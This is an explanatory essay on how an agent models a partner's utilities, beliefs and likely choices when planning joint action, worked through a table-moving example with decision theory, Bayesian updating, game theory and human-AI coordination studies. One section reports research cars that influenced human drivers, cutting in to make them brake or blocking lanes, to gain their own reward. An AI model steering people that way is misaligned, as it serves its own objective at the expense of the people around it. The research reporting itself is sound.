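# How an agent should model a partner's preferences, beliefs and choices when planning a joint action

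## What does an agent need to know about a partner before planning a joint action?

A joint action is one that two or more agents bring about by coordinating what they do, such as carrying a table down a staircase, singing a duet or organising a strike. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions, including people, robots and AI programs. The planner is the agent whose decision is under study, and the partner is the other agent. Philosophers, game theorists and AI researchers ask different questions about joint action, but they all have to deal with the fact that the planner controls only part of it. To choose well, the planner needs some view of what the partner is going to do, and that usually means a view of what the partner wants, believes and is able to do.

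Researchers disagree about what it takes for two agents to count as acting together. Michael and Pacherie (2014), in *On Commitments and Other Uncertainty Reduction Tools*, start from a broad definition from psychology, which requires only that individuals coordinate their actions in space and time to change something around them. Many philosophers require more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes John Searle's example of people scattered about a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain, and a dance troupe that makes exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle attributes the difference to their intentions. Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, denies that shared intentions are necessary. Dancers under an authoritarian choreographer may each intend only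 to perform their own steps, and a vain one may wish the others would stay at home, yet they still perform the ballet together. On this account, an activity is shared when it follows a common plan, and does so because of the plan rather than by luck.

A joint plan assigns actions to both agents that together bring about an outcome, meaning a state of the world. Such a plan can exist before the partner has any intention about it. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) study artificial agents that must cooperate with partners they have never met. They describe the task as joint planning with decentralised execution, in which the agent works out a plan for both parties and then executes only its own half. The partner may have a different plan in mind. In an example from Michael Bratman's work, cited in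 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people both intend to paint the house together, but one means to paint it green all over and the other purple.

### Ana, Ben and the table

Ana and Ben are clearing a flat. Ana, the planner, can start moving a table that takes two people to carry, or pack boxes alone. Ben, the partner, sees what she does and then acts. If she starts on the table, he can join her or do something else; if she packs, he does something else. Ana does not know whether Ben likes lifting or has a bad back. Each number is how much Ana or Ben values an outcome.

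| What happens | Ana | Ben, if he likes lifting | Ben, if he has a bad back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana starts carrying, Ben joins | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Ana starts carrying, Ben does something else | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ana packs, Ben does something else | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Because Ben sees Ana's move before he makes his own, he has nothing to guess about her choice. All the guessing is on Ana's side. Game theorists would call "likes lifting" and "has a bad back" two types of Ben, a type being one hypothesis about the partner's utility and beliefs. (In some AI methods a type is a complete rule of behaviour instead.)

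The example treats Ben's bad back as a reason he would rather not lift, though he still could. Tisnikar and colleagues argue for separating what a partner prefers from what it is capable of, and they note that one is easily mistaken for the other. A person who leaves a household robot to carry a bulky object may be following a deliberate strategy, or may be unable to lift it. The difference matters for planning because, in their formal model, an action that needs a capability the partner lacks leaves the world unchanged. If Ben could not lift at all, he might willingly take hold of the table, and Ana would still end up with 0.

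### What the numbers mean

The numbers in the table are utilities, which measure how much an agent values each outcome. Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of preference, not of pleasure or money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* stresses that these preferences need not be selfish. Ben's 5 could come from enjoying the exercise or from being fond of Ana. If he would lift despite his back because he knows she needs the help, then 1 is the wrong number for him. His utility should already include his concern for her, with no separate bonus added for it.

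When an agent is unsure which outcome will follow from an act, the standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. That is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is given the act:

EU(act) = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Let p be the probability that Ben joins if Ana starts carrying the table. Carrying has a utility of 10 if he joins and 0 if he doesn't, so its expected utility is 10p. Packing has a utility of 6 whatever Ben does. Ana should therefore start carrying if p is above 0.6 and pack if it is below.

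The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed to measure utility with lotteries. The agent compares an intermediate outcome with a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The utility of the intermediate outcome is given by the chance of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between the two options. On a scale from 0 to 10, Ana's 6 means that packing for certain is exactly as good to her as a 60 per cent chance of moving the table with Ben and a 40 per cent chance of standing beside it alone.

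Ranking the outcomes would not be enough for Ana to choose. The encyclopedia's entry on expected utility shows why with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. If being dry without an umbrella scores 10, being dry with one scores 5 and being wet scores 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, at 5 against 4. If the scores are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the outcomes are still in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, at 4.4 against 4. Ben chooses after seeing what Ana has done and faces no uncertainty in the example, so he only has to know which option he prefers. If Ana can count on him to take that option, she can predict his choice from the order of his preferences alone.

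Ana's 10 and Ben's 5 can't be meaningfully added, though, because each scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by a hundred would not change his choices. Two people may both prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday, and make the same choices between lotteries over the three, even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. So we can use the table to predict what Ana and Ben will each do, but not to determine which of them has more at stake.

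### Beliefs, policies and Bayes' rule

The usual view in decision theory, which some critics dispute, is that an agent's choices depend on both its beliefs and its desires. Both can be about propositions, which are statements that are true or false, such as "The table has to go today." Ben may believe this statement without wanting it to be true, or the reverse. Even if he loves lifting, he will leave the table alone if he thinks it is staying in the flat. Ana can therefore use his preferences to predict what he will do only if she also knows what he believes about the situation.

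A policy describes the partner more directly, as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, Ben's policy might be "If Ana starts carrying, join nine times out of ten; if she packs, do something else." This is all Ana needs to compute her expected utility, though it doesn't explain why Ben acts as he does. Tisnikar and colleagues note the drawback that policies are specific to particular tasks. Ben's record of helping with tables may be a poor guide to whether he will help with a piano.

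Ana's own uncertainty is a matter of belief too. In the tradition named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, belief comes in degrees, which behave like probabilities, and evidence moves them by a fixed rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives it in a form equivalent to this, where H is a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

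P(H) is the prior, the confidence in H before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, how probable the evidence would be if H were true. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior, the confidence in H after the evidence. If the only hypotheses are H and its negation, P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H).

Suppose Ana is 70 per cent confident at first that Ben likes lifting. Then she sees him walk past a heavy armchair and leave it for her. She estimates that he would do this with probability 0.2 if he likes lifting and 0.8 if he has a bad back. Her new confidence that he likes lifting is 0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.37. If Ben joins exactly when he likes lifting, the expected utility of carrying has dropped from 7 to 3.7, so Ana should now pack.

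People often mistake the likelihood for the posterior, but the two can differ widely. In American mortality figures given in the encyclopedia, 57 per cent of the people who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8 per cent of people that old died. Similarly, even if most people with bad backs don't move armchairs, it doesn't follow that most people who don't move armchairs have bad backs.

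The rule also doesn't specify where its inputs come from. The likelihoods are the hard part for a planner, because they require a model of how each kind of partner would behave. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*. They tested agents built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, in cooperative games such as the kitchen game Overcooked. Their agent holds a probability for each task its partner might be doing and updates it from the moves it observes. It has no access to the partner's actual rule for choosing moves, so it uses its own rule to estimate how likely it would be to make the same moves if it were doing that task. Tisnikar and colleagues point out that the general practice of predicting a partner from one's own policy assumes both agents have the same abilities and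 follow the same conventions. For example, Ana would be assuming equal abilities if she judged Ben's back by her own.

An agent with accurate beliefs about its partner may still act poorly. Goel and colleagues describe agents that correctly infer what the partner has switched to but continue with a plan that no longer fits. They call this the belief-action gap, and measure it as the share of decision points at which the agent's belief about the partner is correct but its action does not complement what the partner is doing.

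### Shared and partly conflicting interests

The importance of knowing a partner's preferences depends on how far the two agents want the same thing. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes a range from games of pure common interest, where whatever is better for one agent is better for the other, to games of pure conflict, where one agent's gain is always the other's loss. The broad class of mixed-motive games lies between them. Pure conflict is unusual. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and only the ranking of outcomes counts, the great majority contain some common interest.

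A small change in incentives can turn common interest into mixed motives. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of a football team whose members all want to win and are happy to play whatever role the best strategy requires. If players are paid a bonus for each goal they personally score, each has a reason to shoot even when a pass would serve the team better. A player can then no longer rely on his teammates to act in his interest.

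Ana does not know which of these situations she is in. If Ben likes lifting, they both most want to move the table together, and if she packs because she wrongly expects him to refuse, she loses 4 and he loses 3. If Ben has a bad back, moving the table together is his worst outcome, and he does not care which of the other two happens. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls failures between agents with the same goal miscoordination, and failures between agents with different goals conflict. It lists better modelling of other agents as one of the research directions for miscoordination. Better modelling would help Ana in both situations, but if Ben has a bad back, it can at most save her from waiting at the table for help that is not coming.

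### Three kinds of uncertainty

Michael and Pacherie sort the things a planner may be unsure of into three groups, and illustrate them with a walking tour of Scotland. Motivational uncertainty is doubt about whether the partner's interests match one's own, and about whether they will go on matching. Nobody wants to set out with a companion who may lose heart after a few days and leave them alone in the middle of Rannoch Moor. But suppose the companion, Andrew, is keen, experienced and sure to stay the course. There is still instrumental uncertainty, about how to reach the goal and who does what: the time of year, the route, how many miles a day are realistic on moorland, who buys the train tickets. And even if both walkers want the trip and have the same plan in their heads, each may be unsure whether the other realises this. That is common ground uncertainty, and it can stop the trip from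 happening at all. (Common knowledge, where each knows that the other knows, and so on without end, would remove it completely.)

The paper presents this as a rough distinction, with groups that are expected to overlap. In the flat, whether Ben likes lifting is a motivational question, which end of the table he should take is an instrumental one, and whether he realises that Ana is counting on him is a question of common ground. His walking past the armchair could bear on any of these, since he may dislike lifting, may have thought the armchair was Ana's job, or may not have known she was hoping for help. The payoff table includes only the motivational doubt, which makes the arithmetic easy but the example somewhat simpler than a real situation.

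Michael and Pacherie argue that people need to reduce this uncertainty only until the expected benefits of acting together outweigh the costs of failed coordination. They focus mainly on how commitments help to do this. Ana can accept any risk below 40 per cent that Ben will leave her standing at the table. Once she has learned enough about his back to put the risk below that figure, learning more would not change what she does.

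### Ben's utility as known or as uncertain

Ana can arrive at her probability in two broad ways. One is to make the known-utility assumption, where she takes Ben's utility as given and predicts that he will choose the action that maximises it. If she thinks he likes lifting, joining is worth 5 to him and anything else is worth 2, so she gives his joining a probability of 1 and should start carrying. If she thinks he has a bad back, joining is worth only 1 to him and anything else is still worth 2, so she gives his joining a probability of 0 and should pack.

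She can instead use an uncertain-preference model. She assigns probabilities to the utilities Ben might have, works out what he would do under each, and uses the results to weigh her own options. She can treat uncertainty about his beliefs, or about how reliably he picks the option he prefers, in the same way. She needs more information for this model, including a prior and, if she wants to learn from what Ben does, likelihoods.

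Formally, the known-utility assumption is the special case in which one type of Ben has probability 1. Updating by Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 1, whatever the evidence. If Ana is certain that Ben likes lifting, she will still expect him to help her lift the table after watching him walk past one armchair after another.

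## What follows from assuming that the partner maximises a known utility?

When Ana predicts that Ben will help because he likes lifting, she assumes that she has his utilities right, that he can foresee what each of his actions will lead to, and that he will pick the action with the best result. Any of these assumptions can fail on its own. Ben may love lifting but wrongly believe that the table won't fit through the door, or he may know that he would enjoy helping and still stay on the sofa.

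*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes a case in which a person shares the robot's goal and lacks only foresight. The person takes an object from the robot and puts it down somewhere else, and both aim to keep the person's movements comfortable. Someone who takes a mug may grip it in whatever way is easiest at that moment, even if they then have to change their grip to put it on a shelf. A robot that assumed people had full foresight would predict the wrong grip. Dragan and her colleagues had their robot assume that people look only one step ahead, and it held the object out so that the easiest grip was also a good one for the shelf.

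### When the partner moves second

In the original example Ben sees what Ana does before he acts, so she can work backwards. For each of her own actions she finds Ben's best response, meaning the action that gives him the highest utility given hers. Then she compares the results by her own utilities. If a is Ana's action and b is Ben's:

Ben's response to a = the b that maximises U_Ben(a, b)

Ana's choice = the a that maximises U_Ana(a, Ben's response to a)

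Game theorists call this a leader–follower game, or a Stackelberg game. It gives the answers Ana has already reached, which are to start on the table if Ben likes lifting and to pack if he has a bad back. Ben's predicted behaviour depends on what Ana does. This matters if, for example, he is wrapping plates when she decides. If she predicted that he would keep wrapping them whatever she did, she would pack, and the table would stay where it is, although he would have joined her as soon as she took hold of it.

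Autonomous cars used to predict where other cars would go and plan to stay out of their way, which according to Dragan could leave them unable to merge on a highway or stuck at a four-way stop. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) instead modelled the human driver as an optimal planner who responds to what the car does. They estimated the driver's reward function (roughly, a utility for each moment of driving) from examples of human driving. This function is a weighted sum of features such as the distances to the lane boundaries and to other cars (Sadigh, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*). The car looked for the plan that would serve it best given the driver's predicted response, carried out the first step, and then planned again.

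The resulting manoeuvres looked like signals, although nobody had programmed the car to signal. The car merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to get a driver to move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the driver would go first. In a driving simulator with real people, it earned significantly more of its own reward than a car that treated people as moving obstacles. The model evidently predicted drivers well enough to influence them, but the drivers may not have liked how the car behaved.

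The driver in this model takes the car's plan as fixed and does not try to influence it in return. Dragan gives three reasons for not modelling the driver as solving the whole game. First, the computation is intractable. Second, a game between agents with different goals has many solutions, and the car can't tell which one the driver has in mind. Third, people don't make everyday decisions that way. She also found the early models disappointing because they assumed both parties know everything.

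Later papers changed different parts of the model. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) treated drivers as only noisily optimal and had the car estimate each driver's utility on the road. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) kept the optimising driver but changed the utility so that the driver also cares about the car's goals. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) let the car switch between models as it drove, including one in which the driver expects the car to keep a constant speed and one in which the driver responds optimally to the car's actual plan. Both of these models still need a known reward function.

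### When both choose at the same time

Now suppose Ana is in the kitchen and Ben is in the bedroom. Each has to decide, without seeing the other, whether to go to the table or carry on with something else. Both know that Ben likes lifting. Waiting at the table alone is worth 0 to either of them.

| | Ben goes to lift | Ben does something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana goes to lift** | Ana 10, Ben 5 | Ana 0, Ben 2 |
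| **Ana packs** | Ana 6, Ben 0 | Ana 6, Ben 2 |

As before, Ana should lift only if p, the probability she assigns to Ben lifting, is at least 0.6. Let q be the probability Ben assigns to Ana lifting. Lifting is worth 5q to him and doing something else is worth 2, so he should lift only if q is at least 0.4.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither agent could do better by changing their own choice alone. Both lifting is an equilibrium. So is neither lifting, because Ana is better off packing if Ben is doing something else, and Ben is better off doing something else if Ana is packing. In a third equilibrium, Ana lifts with probability 0.4 and Ben with probability 0.6, which makes each indifferent between lifting and not lifting. The expected utilities are then 6 for Ana and 2 for Ben, the same as if neither lifted.

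Ana therefore can't predict what Ben will do just by knowing his utilities and assuming he maximises them. He will lift if he thinks she is likely enough to lift, and she will lift if she thinks he is likely enough to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) uses the term "strategic uncertainty" for doubt about what the other players will do, and distinguishes it from doubt about their payoffs. A player who learns the others' payoffs can work out which choices would be rational for them, but there may be more than one.

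The game is a version of the Stag Hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, discuss a version by the game theorist Robert Aumann with two hunters. Each gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Both would prefer to hunt the stag together, but a hunter should go after it only if the other is at least 87.5 per cent likely to do the same.

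*Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), an experimental study, treats hunting the stag as less risky when it is the best choice for a wider range of beliefs about what the partner will do. Lifting is Ana's best choice for 40 per cent of the probabilities she might assign to Ben lifting, and Ben's best choice for 60 per cent of the probabilities he might assign to Ana lifting. By this measure, going to the table is riskier for Ana than for Ben, although she would also gain more from moving it than from packing.

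### What the players would have to know

Two standard concepts in game theory show how much Ana could settle by thinking harder about Ben's rationality.

An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the other player will do, where that belief allows only for actions that are themselves best responses to some belief, and so on. To find the rationalizable actions, we delete any action that is not a best response to any belief, then repeat with the remaining actions until we can delete no more. Two rational players who know each other's payoffs can rule out the deleted actions, but no others, if both know that they are rational, both know that they know it, and so on. Their beliefs about each other's choices don't have to be correct.

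We can't delete any actions in the flat example. Ana may lift because she expects Ben to lift, while Ben does something else because he expects her to pack. Ana is then left at the table without help, even though neither of them has reasoned badly.

Deletion does work if both know that Ben has a bad back. Suppose lifting is worth at most 1 to him, and still 0 if he ends up waiting alone at the table. Doing something else gives him 2 whatever Ana does, so we can delete lifting for him. Lifting is then worth 0 to Ana, so we can delete it for her too. The only remaining prediction is that neither lifts, and Ana can reach it knowing only Ben's utilities and that he is rational.

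Nash equilibrium also requires the players to be right about each other. If a game has exactly one rational way to play, that way must be a Nash equilibrium, because rational players would foresee it and any player with a better response would choose that response instead. But this argument doesn't determine which equilibrium to expect when a game has several. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that two players' conjectures, meaning the probabilities each gives to the other's possible actions, form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture. The players don't need an endless chain of knowing that the other knows.

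This also gives a better reading of the third equilibrium in the flat. The 0.4 can be Ben's confidence that Ana will lift, and the 0.6 her confidence that he will, so Ana doesn't have to pick her action at random.

The condition about conjectures is the difficult one for a planner to meet. Ana would have to know what Ben expects her to do, and if she knew that, she could already work out his best response. The theorem describes how the players' expectations are related once each knows the other's, but it doesn't show how Ana could find out what Ben expects.

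### Hi-Lo and the limits of best responses

The flat example is complicated by having a safe option, packing, which the Hi-Lo game lacks. In Hi-Lo, two players each choose High or Low without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Gold and Colman report that virtually everyone in experiments chooses High. Yet both choosing Low is also a Nash equilibrium, since Low is the best response to someone who chooses Low. A player has reason to choose High only if they expect the other to, and the other is in the same position.

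Gold and Colman reject the argument that, with no information about the other player, we should give each of their choices a probability of one half. High would then be worth 1 and Low 0.5, so a rational partner who followed the same argument would choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumed one half. The assumption still leads to a good choice in Hi-Lo, but in the flat the result would be terrible. With p at 0.5, lifting is worth 5 to Ana and packing is worth 6, so she packs. With q at 0.5, lifting is worth 2.5 to Ben and anything else is worth 2, so he goes to the table and waits there alone.

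Caring about each other doesn't help either. In Hi-Lo both players always receive the same amount, so replacing each player's payoff with a weighted average of the two leaves the game unchanged.

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added a principle that rational players choose an equilibrium that is best for everyone, if there is one. They regarded this as a temporary fix, and Harsanyi later gave it up. In another proposal, Stackelberg reasoning, each player chooses as though the other could anticipate their choice. Ana would then treat the simultaneous game like the original one, in which Ben sees her start on the table and joins her. Ben would reason the same way about her, so both would lift. This is a rule of thumb, since neither has to believe that the other can really see their choice, and it doesn't explain why Ana should expect Ben to follow it too.

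### Team reasoning

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden each proposed that people in these games ask "What do we want, and what is my part in it?" rather than "What do I want, and what should I do to get it, given what the other will do?" The players look for the combination of choices that is best for the pair, and each does their share of it. In Hi-Lo, that means High. In the flat, moving the table together is the best outcome for both Ana and Ben, so both should lift. Gold and Colman stress that this changes who is choosing as well as what they want. Two individuals who each pick a row or column still have to predict each other's choice, but a pair that picks one cell of the payoff table does not.

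The answer depends on both players reasoning like this and knowing that they do. Bacharach allowed for doubt about it with a probability, ω, that any given player thinks as part of the team. For the sake of a calculation, suppose that the pair's utility is simply Ana's plus Ben's. Both lifting is then worth 15, Ana waiting alone 2, Ben waiting alone 6, and neither lifting 8. Anyone who isn't thinking as part of the team stays away from the table. If both follow the rule "lift if you are thinking as part of the team", the expected total is:

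15ω² + (2 + 6)ω(1 − ω) + 8(1 − ω)² = 15ω² − 8ω + 8

If ω is above 8/15, or about 0.53, this is more than the 8 they get by never lifting. At an ω of 0.55, a team-reasoning Ana would go to the table, although her own expected utility there is only 5.5, compared with 6 for packing.

Bacharach accepted this consequence. It becomes extreme in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who wants the highest total should cooperate even if the other is certain to defect, since 5 is more than 2. Sugden's version rules this out, because his players reason as a team only if they have some assurance that the other will too, and only if everyone gains by it. He would want Ana to have good reason to count on Ben before she put down her boxes.

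Several objections concern where the team and its goals come from. Bacharach thought that people come to see themselves as part of a "we" through a psychological process, not by choice. Sugden thought that people can choose it, but that the choice can't be judged by how well it serves their goals, because we first have to say whose goals count. Gold and Colman are sympathetic to team reasoning, but they think the problems with showing that rationality requires it probably can't be overcome. If so, to predict whether Ben will lift, Ana still has to estimate whether he thinks of the two of them as a team.

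*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) objects that the theory is too general, because for any outcome that can't be improved for one player without making another worse off, someone can invent a team utility function that recommends it. Fixing the function in advance, for example as the sum of the members' utilities, would avoid this but requires an assumption about how to compare Ana's utilities with Ben's. Their scales have no common unit, so without that assumption the 15 in the calculation above is meaningless.

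### Virtual bargaining

Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, instead derive the pair's goal from its members. They propose that people choose what they would agree to do if they could negotiate openly. Misyak and Chater first limit the options to feasible agreements, in which neither player can gain at the other's expense by breaking the agreement. They then follow John Nash's theory of bargaining and choose the agreement with the highest product of the players' gains, each measured against what that player would get with no agreement.

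If Ana and Ben agree on nothing, she packs and he does something else, which gives her a utility of 6 and him 2. Moving the table together would give her 4 more and him 3 more, and the product of these gains is 12. No other outcome in the payoff table is a gain for either of them, so they move the table. Using the product also avoids the problem with sums, because multiplying all of Ben's utilities by a hundred would make every product a hundred times larger and leave their order unchanged.

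The two rules can disagree. If players must coordinate on either 10 and 1 or 5 and 5, and otherwise get nothing, the sum favours the first and the product the second. Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022), in *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, add the case of a poor sidekick who hands a stolen watch to a rich gangster. A team that wanted the highest total might let the sidekick keep the watch, but both know that the gangster will keep it. They also emphasise that a virtual bargain has to rest on what is openly known between the two parties. Suppose two business rivals sit down at a restaurant table where only one seat has a good view of the sea. One lives far inland and hasn't seen the sea for years, and each has privately found out where the other lives. Unless it is out in the open that both know this, the visitor can't simply take the better seat.

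Misyak and Chater tested the theory with a Prisoner's Dilemma that had a third option, the boobytrap. Setting the trap has the same effect as cooperating, except that the player loses 1 point and a partner who defects loses 100. Each player gets 30 points if both cooperate and 20 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 40. Standard theory predicts that nobody will set the trap, because cooperating is always 1 point better, and that both players will then defect. Virtual bargainers should set it just often enough to deter defection, about 7 per cent of the time.

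Eighteen students at the University of Warwick played for money, with a new anonymous partner each round. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma they defected 92.5 per cent of the time. With the boobytrap available to both players, they defected 8.9 per cent of the time, cooperated 69.4 per cent and set the trap 21.7 per cent. Mutual defection, the only Nash equilibrium, never happened in these 90 games.

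Standard theory can explain most of this. If one partner in five sets a trap that costs a defector 100, not defecting is a best response. The theory doesn't explain why anyone pays to set the trap. Misyak and Chater consider two other explanations, that people choose somewhat at random and that they like to come out well ahead of the other player, and propose further experiments to distinguish these from virtual bargaining.

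Gold and Colman object that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement. Ana may be sure that she and Ben would have agreed to lift if they had talked, but they didn't talk, and it isn't clear why her certainty should make her expect him at the table. A designer of artificial agents faces a further difficulty, because the agent needs a theory of how real bargaining turns out. *How could we make a social robot?* points out that even a trade of a single item is hard to model when neither side knows what the item is worth to the other.

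Virtual bargaining therefore still requires the planner to know the partner's utility. Chater and colleagues describe a party where every student would privately prefer not to drink heavily but believes that the others want to. They all drink heavily, against their own preferences, because that is the agreement they imagine they would reach.

### When the partner makes mistakes

So far Ben has always made good choices by his own standards. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied what happens when AI agents wrongly assume this about people. At the time, AI systems had beaten human experts at two-player games after training against copies of themselves, without ever having seen a human play. Carroll and colleagues suspected that this worked because the games were competitive.

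They illustrate the point with two small game trees, in which the AI moves first and the human second. In the zero-sum game, where whatever one player gains the other loses, the AI picks the branch on which the human's best reply would leave it with 3. The human replies badly and the AI gets 7. In the common-payoff game, where both players get the same amount, the AI picks the branch on which the human's best reply would give them both 8. The human replies badly and they both get 1, the worst result in the tree. A mistake that would help the AI against an opponent hurts it when the human is a partner, and the harm is greater if the AI's plan relies entirely on the partner replying well. Ana relies on her partner in this way whenever she takes hold of the table.

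The experiment used a simplified version of the kitchen game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, and the team scores 20 points for each soup. Each game lasted 400 time steps. The five kitchens posed different difficulties. One was so cramped that the cooks easily collided, and in another neither cook could make and serve a soup alone. Because the cooks shared the score, the partner's goal was known, and the agents could be wrong only about how the partner would pursue it.

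Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They split the recordings into two halves and trained a program on each half to imitate human play. One of these programs served as a model of people that agents could train with. The other stood in for a human partner in the tests. They then compared agents of two kinds:

- Agents that had never met human play. Some trained with copies of themselves (self-play) or with a small population of other agents. Another, the coupled planner, computed the best joint plan for both cooks, took one step, and computed it again.
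- Agents that trained or planned with the model of human play as their partner.

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. They did much worse with the stand-in human, and struggled to match a program that only imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did considerably better. The coupled planner, which Carroll and colleagues could run in only two of the kitchens, had the same problem as the self-play and population-trained agents, largely because it expected its partner to move optimally and people are much slower. Replanning after every step didn't fix this, since each new plan assumed that the partner would move optimally from then on.

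This need not conflict with an earlier study that Dragan describes, in which 234 people worked with a robot avatar to visit a set of targets by the shortest route. A robot that recomputed the best joint plan as the person went along finished significantly faster than one that stuck to its first plan. Replanning can be better than not adapting at all and still fall short of a good model of the partner.

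However, the model has to be good. A planner that used an exact copy of the stand-in human as its model did well, but one that used the other imitation program, trained on different recordings of the same game, often got stuck in loops and scored little or nothing. This happened partly because Carroll and colleagues had removed all randomness from both sides to keep the computation manageable.

Carroll and colleagues then paired three of the agents with 60 people recruited online, each of whom played all five kitchens with a single agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other agents in the remaining two, where the human model was poor. Its advantage was smaller with real people than with the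 stand-in human. They suggest that real people learn an agent's habits and work around them, which mostly helps the agents with odd habits.

The result also depends somewhat on which games are included. The analysis excluded 41 games, including many in which people got in the agent's way or watched it instead of cooking. When the uncooperative games are included, the advantage over self-play narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.06).

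Some of the failures came more from the choice between equilibria than from human error. In a ring-shaped kitchen, two cooks can work equally well by both going clockwise or both going anticlockwise. The self-play agents usually expected one direction for each part of the task. People had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, and would wait for a soup from it while the person filled the bottom one.

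Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that training with any sufficiently varied partner would have worked as well as training with a model of people, but they couldn't rule it out. Researchers have since trained agents with much more diverse partners. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies how language models coordinate without communicating.

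## Should a partner's choice be deduced from rationality or estimated as an unknown?

To decide whether to start carrying the table, Ana needs the probability that Ben will help. She could try to deduce it by working out what a rational Ben would do if he expected her to be rational too. Or she could estimate it as she would the chance of rain, using what she knows about Ben and about people who help their friends move house. In 1982, *Management Science* published a dispute over which approach a player in a game should take.

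### The dispute in Management Science

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, asked what becomes of game theory if probabilities are personal degrees of belief. They started from the ordinary rule for decisions under uncertainty, that a player should assign probabilities to the others' possible moves and then choose the action with the highest expected utility. They also assumed that Bayesian rationality does not determine those probabilities. Whether the other players are rational, whether they think the player is rational, and what they want and believe are all factual questions. A player should therefore use all the evidence about how the others have behaved and how they are likely to behave now. Rational players who follow this advice may reach a Nash equilibrium, but they may also reach an outcome that no game theorist would call a solution.

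Suppose Ana has helped with twelve house moves, and on nine of them the friend who turned up was willing to lift. From this record alone, she might estimate the probability that Ben joins at 0.75 and decide to start carrying. She would not have assumed anything about his utility or rationality.

Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this ignores the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. In his view, game theory's solution concepts express mathematically what it means to act rationally among people who have that expectation. He added that the theory is useful even when the players do not expect complete rationality, because it can help them form reasonable expectations about each other.

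He has a point if both Ana and Ben know that Ben has a bad back. A rational Ben will then leave the table alone, and nine people out of twelve who lifted cheerfully are no reason to expect otherwise. But Kadane and Larkey can accept this, since Ana should use both Ben's bad back and his good sense as evidence about him. The remaining dispute is over how much she can deduce from assuming that each of them is rational and expects the other to be. If both know that Ben likes lifting, and each has to choose without seeing the other, she can deduce very little, because rational players may both lift or both stay away.

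Kadane and Larkey replied in the same issue, Harsanyi added a rejoinder, and other researchers joined the debate the following year. *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* (1983) called the two approaches "virtually first cousins" but said their differences should matter to managers. Alvin Roth discussed experimental and other empirical results in *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1983). Michael Rothkopf took a middle position in *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* (1983), which deals mainly with bidding. He proposed models in which competitors act partly on rational analysis and partly on other factors.

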